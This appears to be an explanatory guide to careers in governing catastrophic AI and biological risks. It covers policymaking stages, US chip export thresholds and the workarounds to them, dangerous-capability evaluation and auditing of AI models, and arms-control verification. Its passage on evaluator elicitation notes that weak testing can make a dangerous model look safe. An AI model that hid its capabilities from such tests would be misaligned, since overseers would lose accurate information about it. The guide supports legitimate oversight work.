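# Expertise and career routes for governing catastrophic AI and biological risks

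## What does governing a catastrophic AI or biological risk consist of, and who does it?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms millions of people or cripples societies. Pandemics are the best-documented source of such risk, and they can begin with a natural pathogen, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer and more disputed source. Governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions, agreements and company rules people use to manage a risk, and the work of making and enforcing them.

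COVID-19, the obvious biological case, killed millions of people. In early 2020 officials did not know whether people caught the virus from the air or from surfaces, whether masks would help, or how soon anyone could make a vaccine. *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, names some policies that could lower the risk from the next pandemic, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, limits on dangerous experiments, and government promises to buy a vaccine before it exists, which give manufacturers a reason to develop one.

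No AI system has caused deaths on that scale, so governing AI risk is a precaution. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, defined by a performance threshold. These chips supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* recounts that within months the chipmaker Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold. The immediate aim of the controls was to slow a rival state's access to compute, so they are security policy at least as much as safety policy. They are still one of the few hard legal limits any government has placed on the inputs to advanced AI.

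Biological risks are better understood than AI risks. 80,000 Hours ranks AI as the more pressing problem, but it calls the argument for working on pandemics "much less speculative" and acknowledges that many people doubt core parts of the argument about AI. Pandemic planners can start from past outbreaks, while AI policy analysts often have to show that a danger is real before proposing a rule, and the systems it covers may change before it takes effect.

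### From a noticed problem to a checked rule

*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) defines policy as the decisions societies make, through their governments, about what to permit and what to encourage. This definition covers research budgets and liability laws as well as bans. Companies and international bodies make comparable decisions about their own conduct. Most such decisions go through five stages, though seldom in strict order: somebody notices a problem, designs a measure, gets it adopted, puts it into effect, and checks whether people comply.

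In the noticing stage, an analyst usually writes a briefing, a few pages explaining to a minister, legislator or company board what has changed and why it matters. An epidemiologist might write one about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. In AI, non-profits such as Palisade Research test models for dangerous abilities and report the findings to policymakers, while Epoch AI tracks and forecasts the pace of development.

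Design turns the worry into something a law or contract can contain, such as a definition, a threshold or a list of who must do what. The people who do this work write options papers, draft standards and recommendations. Much of their time goes into checking whether an agency could enforce the rule and whether anyone can test the safeguard. The chip controls were weak in this respect because a manufacturer could get under the threshold by changing one specification. People outside government do a good deal of this work, and not all of them are senior. The Apollo Program for Biodefense, a set of recommendations that 80,000 Hours credits with some influence on the Biden administration's priorities, incorporated research by Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, neither of whom had a doctorate at the time.

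The adoption stage produces bill text, an amendment, a budget line, the wording of an international agreement, or a safety policy that a company's board approves. In the US Congress, two kinds of staff draft and negotiate legislation. Personal staff serve one member and cover everything from constituents' letters to a portfolio of policy areas. Committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, are usually more involved in writing legislation. US states also legislate on AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy shifted toward deregulation.

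Implementation is all the work that turns a signed text into changed practice. An export-control office writes licensing rules. A standards body writes a test protocol, which specifies the tests a laboratory runs on a product or an AI model, the conditions for running them, and what result counts as a failure. A health ministry signs purchase contracts and prints instructions for vaccinators in the right languages. Such tasks can decide the outcome, as with the R21 malaria vaccine, which was held up by problems with financing, public communication and the training of health workers after the science had succeeded.

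80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. To show why government needs skilled staff, it cites the American opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, after which deaths kept rising through 2022. The example only partly supports the argument, because those laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. Better implementation of the same laws might have changed little. The example does support redesigning policy whenever the threat changes. The House of Representatives did something similar for chips in January 2026, when it voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

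Checking compliance produces an inspection report, an audit or the results of a model evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. 80,000 Hours reported that in early 2023 the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before release, with the companies taking part voluntarily. The testing team later became a separate organisation, METR. China introduced rules the same year that require companies offering generative AI to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities. In biology, inspectors visit high-containment laboratories and report the failings they find.

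A regulator can lack the staff for this last stage. Brundage and Bryson give an example from before the current AI boom. When drivers reported that Toyota cars accelerated on their own, the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help examine the cars' control systems.

### Who employs the people who do it

Few employers work on every stage. The table gives the usual division of labour, with examples from several countries.

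| Employer | Main stages | Typical products | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Adopting; overseeing agencies and their budgets | Bill text, amendments, questions for hearings | Committees of the US Congress; the legislatures of California and New York |
| Ministries and agencies | Designing, implementing, checking | Regulations, licences, guidance, purchase contracts | US Commerce Department; European AI Office; health ministries |
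| Testing institutes and auditors | Noticing, checking | Test protocols, evaluation reports | UK AI Security Institute; the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, originally called the US AI Safety Institute; METR |
| Think tanks and university centres | Noticing, designing | Briefings, options papers, forecasts | Centre for the Governance of AI (UK); RAND (US); Concordia AI (China) |
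| AI companies | All stages for their own rules; lobbying on public ones | Internal safety policies, security standards, test results | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| Public-health bodies | Noticing, implementing | Outbreak reports, vaccination plans | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| International organisations | Designing, adopting, coordinating | Agreements, shared standards, joint programmes | World Health Organization, EU, UN |
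| Funders | Paying for outside work at any stage | Calls for proposals, grants | Coefficient Giving, Sentinel Bio |

National governments have a near-monopoly on some of the tools for governing these risks, including regulation, intelligence and diplomacy. In the United States, political appointees set direction, and career civil servants carry out policy across administrations. The governing party chooses the appointees, and they leave when it leaves office. Many people move between government, think tanks and contractors, although citizenship and party rules prevent some of these moves.

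Funders matter because they decide which outside bodies have staff at all. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, names four defences that the funder wants more people to work on: protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation in buildings, early-warning systems, and medical countermeasures that developers can produce quickly. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so agreement between the two about what the field needs is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected observers.

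### Doing the work of a field, and being able to talk with those who do

A chip rule draws on hardware engineering, trade law and knowledge of China, while a vaccine programme draws on immunology, manufacturing and public finance. Nobody masters all of these fields. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) makes a distinction that helps describe what a person needs instead. Contributory expertise is enough skill to add to a field's own work, and interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with its practitioners and analyse what they do. A virologist who runs experiments has contributory expertise in virology. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists and can follow their disputes, but could not build a detector, has interactional expertise in physics.

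Collins and Evans's main case is the advice government scientists gave on sheep in Cumbria, north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. Local farmers knew how sheep graze there and how rainwater moves over the fells, and they had lived for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Drawing on fieldwork by Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded that of the scientists, though they held no certificates. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice, and they lacked interactional expertise. Collins and Evans infer that two bodies of knowledge can be combined even if only one party understands the other's field, but that only this party can take responsibility for the combination. They add that a translator between fields needs interactional expertise in each.

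Suppose a health ministry asks an official to specify an early-warning system that sequences genetic material in airport and sewage samples. A computational biologist proposes which pattern in the data should trigger an alarm. Engineers say how many samples their machines can process. Disease modellers recommend where to sample, a policy specialist worries that someone could misuse the results, and an operations manager reports that each city has its own procurement rules. The official has to notice that a more sensitive alarm means more false alarms, that extra sites may exceed the machines' capacity, and that the modellers' best location may be one where no contract is possible, even though she will never write the detection software or build the sequencer. If she cannot follow one of these specialists, she must accept that person's recommendation whole, and the others' work then depends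 on a choice that nobody has examined. Contributory expertise in one of the fields would help her, but acquiring it in all five would take several careers.

Most governance posts involve coordination rather than technical work. The exceptions are technical posts, such as designing model evaluations, which requires the ability to do machine learning, or validating diagnostic tests, which requires the ability to work in a laboratory. Even for coordinators, some hands-on experience seems to matter. Collins and Evans describe managers of a large gravitational-wave project who could not do all the science they oversaw, and argue that such people manage better if they have once contributed to a related science. They call this "referred expertise". They also argue that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on technical questions outside their own specialism. A doctorate in machine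 learning therefore gives its holder no special authority on pathogens, or vice versa.

Collins and Evans built these categories from case studies and their own fieldwork experience. They admit that the boundaries blur and that some scientists deny that sociologists ever reach the interactional level. They did not test whether officials with more interactional expertise make better decisions. The closest support from within AI governance is testimony from several experts, who told 80,000 Hours that acting as a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations is among the most useful skills in the field.

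### How many people do this work

Nobody has counted the people who do this work, and the published figures are guesses, some more careful than others. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* gives a "best guess" that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance worldwide, including both researchers and policy practitioners. It then supposes that less than a tenth of them work on coordination between China and the West, and combines the two guesses to conclude that "only around 100 people" did so as of 2021. 80,000 Hours has since added events from 2025 to the guide, but the estimate is still dated 2021.

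Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents and non-technical work, including policy, governance and advocacy, about 500. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100. He compiled a list of organisations and made what he calls an "intuitive guess" for each after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader noted that his figures for past years had risen since the earlier edition, and suggested that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. He now counted each organisation's current staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the figures for early years.

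The larger problem is that the list leaves out many people who work on AI governance. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US testing centre account for 85 of the non-technical posts, roughly one in six. But the list has no entry for congressional staff or for the officials who administer chip export controls, although both shape AI policy more directly than many of the research groups listed. The figure of 500 covers specialist organisations, and the number of people whose jobs include some AI governance must be much higher.

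Estimates for biology diverge even more because they count different things. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives its author's own count of about 160 people working full-time to reduce existential biological risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* repeats that number without making a new count. For pandemics in general, 80,000 Hours says only that there are "thousands" of workers, and spending suggests that even this is low. Its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites estimates of $27 billion for American biodefence spending in 2026 and, from April 2024, around $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. A vaccine buyer in a health ministry or an inspector of high-containment laboratories would be in the larger group but not among the 160,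 though both do governance work directly relevant to catastrophic outbreaks.

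## What do technology policy and technical AI knowledge contribute?

An official who administers chip export controls needs both technical AI knowledge and technology policy knowledge. Technical AI knowledge covers how AI systems and their chips work, including how developers train a model, what slows training down, and what a test of the finished model can reveal. Technology policy knowledge covers how institutions act on a technology, including how an agency makes a binding rule, how a standards body agrees on a test method, how a government buyer writes a safety requirement into a contract, and how a scientific adviser gets a finding to a minister in time to affect the decision.

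People often understand technology policy without having technical AI knowledge, or the reverse. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of watermarks, signals in AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a detection program can. Watermarking gained support among policymakers although it was unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. An engineer could have advised them on how well watermarks survive tampering, but might not have known which body was drafting the standard or when comments were due.

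### The chip export rules in numbers

The public thresholds in the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China illustrate what technology policy and technical AI knowledge each contribute. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), the original rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applied a new licence requirement to chips that met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. Its calculating speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. Both properties matter for training a large model because developers spread the work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results.

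Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip at the time, met both conditions. By Nvidia's specifications, it exchanges 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers an altered chip, the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges only 400 gigabytes per second, so it met only one condition and fell outside the rule.

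It is unclear whether this gap arose because officials did not understand chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rewrite that followed a year later, states that the bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry specialists, before issuing the first version. The bureau was also in a hurry, because it feared that six months' notice would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. It therefore used an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. That decision required policy knowledge, since officials had to know that the law allowed such a rule and judge that issuing an imperfect one immediately was better than waiting for a better one.

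The bureau received 43 comments. Some pointed out that there was more than one way to calculate the speed figure. One commenter wrote that only the few people expert in both the export regulations and semiconductors could fully understand the rule. The bureau disagreed, but it simplified the text and worked with its advisory committees on new thresholds.

Technical knowledge changed the result at this step. The bureau had learned that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. A slower link was evidently a nuisance that a capable developer could live with. So the bureau dropped the link condition and made calculating speed sufficient by itself, using a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

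**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations, so the A800's 312 trillion operations per second are 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Bit length is the length of the longest number going into the multiplication, which is 16 here, so the A800's TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. This exceeded the new threshold of 4,800, so the A800 now needed a licence however slow its link was.

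A manufacturer might respond by selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. To prevent this, the bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Suppose a company replaces one large chip with three small ones, each with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 280 square millimetres. Each is far below 4,800, but 1,700 ÷ 280 is about 6.1, so all three need licences. The area includes only silicon made with newer, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap older silicon. Anticipating that workaround requires knowing how chips are manufactured.

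The rewrite also created a lower tier for weaker data-centre chips, for instance those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. Exporters could send these to China only after notifying the bureau. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell just below this tier. Its 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gave it a TPP of 2,368, and its density was too low to meet the tier's other test. The bureau had built its measure around training, and the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed. The H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

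### Thresholds after the politics changed

According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both much stronger chips, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant gave a strong reason to grant it. Under the revision, they would decide case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

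Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 15,832. Chip brochures often print a higher speed that the chip reaches only when many of the numbers it multiplies are zeros. For the H200, this figure is twice as high and would yield a TPP of about 31,664, well over the limit. The bureau's technical notes require the lower figure, so an official who copied the higher one from a brochure would misclassify the chip.

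The MI325X performs 1,300 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,800, one percent under the limit. Officials appear to have set the thresholds to fit two products that the president had already chosen. Engineers could make the rule precise, but they did not decide how much computing power China should be able to buy. Other conditions in the rule have little to do with chip design. For example, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and exporters must certify that their sales will not delay American orders.

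The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on this problem in 2023. It released a rule on 16 November 2026, ten months after the House of Representatives voted to close the same gap by statute. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The capacity of linked data centres is added together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its order.

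Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12 million TPP comes to about 758 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. A technically trained reader would then ask how long a customer can use the chips, because TPP is a rate, and a limit in TPP restricts how much hardware a customer can use at once. Unless the bureau also counts duration, a company could rent 700 chips for a year without a licence but would need one to rent 800 for a week, even though the year-long rental would provide roughly 45 times as much computing.

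Enforcing the November rule will mostly involve checking who owns a data centre's customers. Suppliers must find out whether those customers belong, directly or through subsidiaries, to a company in a restricted country, and if the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it. Lawyers and corporate investigators are better prepared for this work than chip designers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) reports that, by the bureau's own account, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. An adviser who knew all the engineering but spoke only to the bureau might have failed to reach the people making the decision.

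### Six kinds of technical governance work

Defining TPP is an example of technical governance, the technical analysis and tools that make a policy workable. According to Reuel and colleagues, such work can identify a problem that needs a rule, inform the choice between possible rules, or provide a way to enforce one. They sort the field's unsolved problems by the part of AI they concern (data, compute, models or deployment) and by six "capacities", the abilities that a governing body needs. The table pairs each capacity with one job that uses it.

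| Capacity | Meaning | One job |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what AI systems can do and how they affect society | An engineer at a testing institute who builds tasks that reveal whether a model can find flaws in software |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data without unacceptable costs to privacy | A developer who builds a secure way for researchers to study a company's model |
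| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was built or how it behaves | A hardware specialist who works out how to confirm where exported chips are |
| Security | Protecting models, chips and data from theft or tampering | An information-security engineer who guards a model against being copied |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | A standards writer who specifies what counts as adequate testing |
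| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads, and with what effects | An analyst who estimates how many advanced chips each country holds |

Since 2024 lawmakers and officials have started to write several of these capacities into binding rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from a science-policy organisation, names the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as laws that have made assessment central to governing advanced AI. Each law also requires operationalisation, because someone has to turn its wording into a procedure. For monitoring, the January chip rule makes exporters disclose how many units they have sold in the United States, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their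 chip imports and power use. Analysts may soon be able to find in filings figures that they previously had to infer.

Verification has also advanced modestly. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of chips, which it selects itself, before the chips are exported to China. The laboratory may have no financial interest in any party to the sale. Its engineers can confirm how fast the chips are, but not what the buyer will do with them. Reuel and colleagues list confirming from outside what work a chip is performing as an open problem. Arms control has faced similar verification problems for longer.

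Some of the six capacities conflict. Wider access to a model helps outside researchers study it but also gives thieves more chances to steal it. Hardware that lets a regulator see who is training the largest models could also help a government spy on ordinary users. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge both problems, describe many of the tools as speculative, and do not claim that anyone can build them. They also warn against expecting technical fixes for disputes about values. Technical tools could not have determined, for example, whether selling the H200 to China was wise.

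### What evaluators and auditors do

An evaluator designs and runs model evaluations. An auditor checks a company's claims or conduct against a requirement. This may involve rerunning an evaluation, reading security records or confirming how much compute a training run used. The two jobs overlap, and the same organisation may do both.

Before releasing a model, a company may want to know whether the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. An evaluator first works out with security specialists which steps the attack requires and which ones an amateur could not manage alone. She then builds tasks around those steps on a mock network and runs the model on them many times. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means giving the model the tools, instructions and time that a determined attacker would give it. Without this, a low score may show only that she set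 the model up badly. Afterwards she reads the runs to find successes that came from a shortcut she had overlooked and failures caused by her own software.

An evaluation report has to state how much its result proves. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times. A policy adviser who reads "0 out of 30" as "cannot do it" is making a serious mistake, which a first course in statistics would teach them to avoid.

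A test is also worthless if it examines the wrong property. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, describes the American drug Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 the manufacturer's laboratory approved the liquid after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested its toxicity until patients had started to die. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

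The proposal is modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A regulator would list the requirements for releasing a model, the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one, and someone would check the results. According to the proposal, the main obstacles include writing a complete list and designing experiments that reliably show each requirement is met. The chip laboratories have an easier task because the regulations define TPP precisely, down to the bit length of the numbers used in the calculation. Nobody has defined dangerous abilities as precisely, so model audits currently depend heavily on the auditors' judgement.

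Legislators have begun to create demand for auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see far more than outsiders who test only the finished product, but their access would depend on the company's continued goodwill because the pledges are voluntary.

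The Federation of American Scientists memo addresses this conflict of interest by proposing a federal clearing house that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. The case for the clearing house rests on incentives alone, as auditors would have less reason to please a developer that could not choose to hire them again. The memo overstates the present problem when it asserts that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors", because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. Because joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, the developer most in need of an audit could stay out unless a law or a large customer required one.

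### How people acquire this knowledge

People on the technical side usually start with a degree. 80,000 Hours considers computer science and machine learning the most directly relevant subjects, with physics, mathematics and electrical engineering also useful. People can learn to program and to follow research papers in an engineering job or by studying on their own. Their background determines which problems they can work on. A guide by Reuel and colleagues lists many verification problems for cryptographers and problems in assessment and ecosystem monitoring for statisticians, but no verification problems for people from applied machine learning.

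People learn the policy side mostly by doing it, in an internship, a legislator's office or an agency. Short courses can teach the vocabulary, such as what an interim final rule is, but they are hardly long enough to teach when to use one. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a selective six-day, full-time course on governing advanced AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes a free guide to American institutions called Emerging Tech Policy.

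80,000 Hours also says that a single substantial, widely read analysis of one technical issue can quickly establish its writer as a credible voice. Such a piece might, for example, have examined the 2022 chip rules. The rules' thresholds and the A100's specifications were both public, so anyone who compared them could have warned that a version of the chip with a slower link would fall outside the rules. A weakness of this advice is that writers can't guarantee their work will be widely read, and nobody has counted those who wrote careful analyses that no official read.

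### Are modest technical credentials enough?

80,000 Hours claims that people with credentials they consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington, and that there are far more open roles than qualified people. It spoke to several unnamed experts but gives no figures on vacancies, applicants or hires, so its claim that this knowledge is valued doesn't show how often people who have it get jobs. It also recommends this career to its readers, which gives it some incentive to be optimistic.

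The chip rules provide a rough check of the claim. Calculating a chip's TPP takes multiplication and a careful reading of the technical notes, and seeing that a chip could escape the 2022 rule by failing one of two conditions takes little more. A computer science graduate could do both, and an office might do neither without one. But judging whether the A800 would still be good for training takes experience with large clusters of chips, and devising the density measure takes knowledge of chip manufacturing. The claim is therefore plausible for legislative staff, many think-tank analysts and advisers who explain technical questions to officials.

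Posts that involve producing new technical results require contributory expertise, the ability to do the technical work oneself. 80,000 Hours says that technical governance research needs many of the same skills as AI safety research, and that some roles call for an advanced degree. A person designing tamper-resistant chips or a cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model needs this expertise. So does the person who leads dangerous-capability tests at an institute such as the Commerce Department's testing centre, because a mistake in eliciting a model's capabilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

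Strong technical credentials may not be enough either. 80,000 Hours gives political and bureaucratic skills the same weight as technical ones for policy posts. An engineer who finds a flaw in a threshold still has to explain it in one page, before the comment period closes, to someone who has never read a chip's specifications.

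## What does security studies contribute?

Engineers could define which chips the United States would withhold from China, but whether withholding them makes anyone safer also depends on how the Chinese government responds. It might invest more in its own chip industry, accept a delay, or conclude that the United States is preparing for a conflict. Security studies, an academic field, examines choices like these, including why states and armed groups threaten or use force and what stops them. The field grew up around nuclear weapons, and many of its ideas still assume a small number of governments that can identify one another and have much to lose.

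### Six ideas that governance borrows

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, either by threatening punishment or by making the attack likely to fail. Vaccine stockpiles and early detection work in the second way, because an attacker has less reason to start an outbreak that the target country can quickly contain. These defences also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which threats cannot prevent.

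Punishing an attack requires attribution, which means establishing who carried it out. In the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that Russia had used Novichok nerve agents in Britain and against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. It said only that Russia was "highly likely" responsible for Navalny's poisoning with the toxin epibatidine in 2024, a phrase British intelligence analysts use for probabilities of roughly 80 to 90 percent. Britain also backed a proposed network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. These laboratories could identify a toxin, but investigators would need other evidence, such as travel records or intercepted messages, to find out who ordered its use.

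An intelligence assessment is a judgement about what an opponent has or intends, made from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* cites official reports that American and British agencies relied on unreliable information about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An analyst assessing a foreign AI project could make a similar mistake. Satellite images may show how many data centres a company has but not what it is training in them, so she has to separate what she has observed from what she infers.

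In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second state's reaction then seems to confirm the first one's fears. Biodefence research can have this effect. Research on how a pathogen might evade a vaccine is useful for both defence and attack, and foreign governments cannot easily tell which is intended. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons, therefore agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. The purpose was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to a background document on the treaty by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The annual exchange now covers national biodefence programmes.

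Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in known silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80, so each side has reason to strike before the other does. An AI system that could find hidden submarines or mobile launchers would create the same incentive even if neither side built more warheads, because those weapons survive by being hard to find.

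Non-proliferation means keeping weapons, or the materials and knowledge for making them, from reaching more states or groups. DNA synthesis companies practise it when they check whether an ordered sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. The approach works best while some necessary ingredient stays scarce. Enriching uranium takes a large, expensive plant, but synthesising DNA gets easier as the equipment improves.

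### Verification across nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Rivals seldom give up a weapon they value unless they can check that the other side is doing the same. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have very different provisions for such checks, although almost the same states belong to all three. Trust & Verify (2025), the newsletter of the verification research group VERTIC, lists 190 members for the nuclear treaty, 193 for the chemical treaty and 189 for the biological treaty.

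Nuclear inspectors mostly count material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For a store or factory, the inspectors' basic calculation is:

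**unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a store opens the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 90, it should end with 160. If inspectors measure only 158, the missing two kilograms could be due to theft or measurement error. That is a quarter of a significant quantity, which is eight kilograms. A factory that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of one percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors cannot rule out theft there by measuring the plutonium alone, so the agency also uses cameras, satellite images and samples from the surroundings.

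The significant quantity is partly a political number. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the lower figure would require the agency, which Moore describes as chronically underfunded, to inspect about twice as often. Timing involves a similar compromise. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but its goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of this uranium within one month, according to IAEA (2025), a report on Iran. The estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it excludes transport and final assembly. A well-prepared state could still finish the components between two inspections.

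In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations, and all of them required a government's permission. The New Arab reports that Iran has not let inspectors into any of the seven nuclear sites that the United States and Israel attacked in June 2025. Without access, inspectors can do little about a uranium stock, even if they know exactly how to weigh it.

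Chemical weapons are harder to define by a weight of material, because factories use some of the same ingredients to make pesticides, plastics and ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore makes states declare their facilities and let OPCW inspectors visit them. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections of the civilian chemical industry and a budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows from this regime, notes that states have declared 97 chemical weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them.

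Undeclared sites are a weakness of this system. Any member of the convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has ever conducted one. One reason may be that a government would embarrass itself if it asked for an inspection and turned out to be wrong. The OPCW nevertheless keeps a round-the-clock situation centre ready to support such missions (OPCW, 2025). Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme. After the Assad government fell, OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme still needed visits. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025 and collected 19 samples and about 6,000 documents.

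The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors and no organisation to implement it. Its Implementation Support Unit organises meetings and collects the yearly declarations, but has no mandate to check whether they are true. In 2022 the members agreed to enlarge the unit from three people to four. Even in the record year, only 113 states submitted a declaration.

Part of the explanation is technical. Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms, because a few cells from a vial can grow into a large stock within days and a laboratory can destroy it almost as fast. The equipment for making a weapon can also make vaccines. The treaty bans agents held without a peaceful justification, so an inspector would have to judge the purpose of the work as well as identify the organism.

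Politics matters at least as much. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out verification when they completed the text in 1971, and the Soviet Union later ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member. Talks on a legally binding inspection protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and biodefence secrets.

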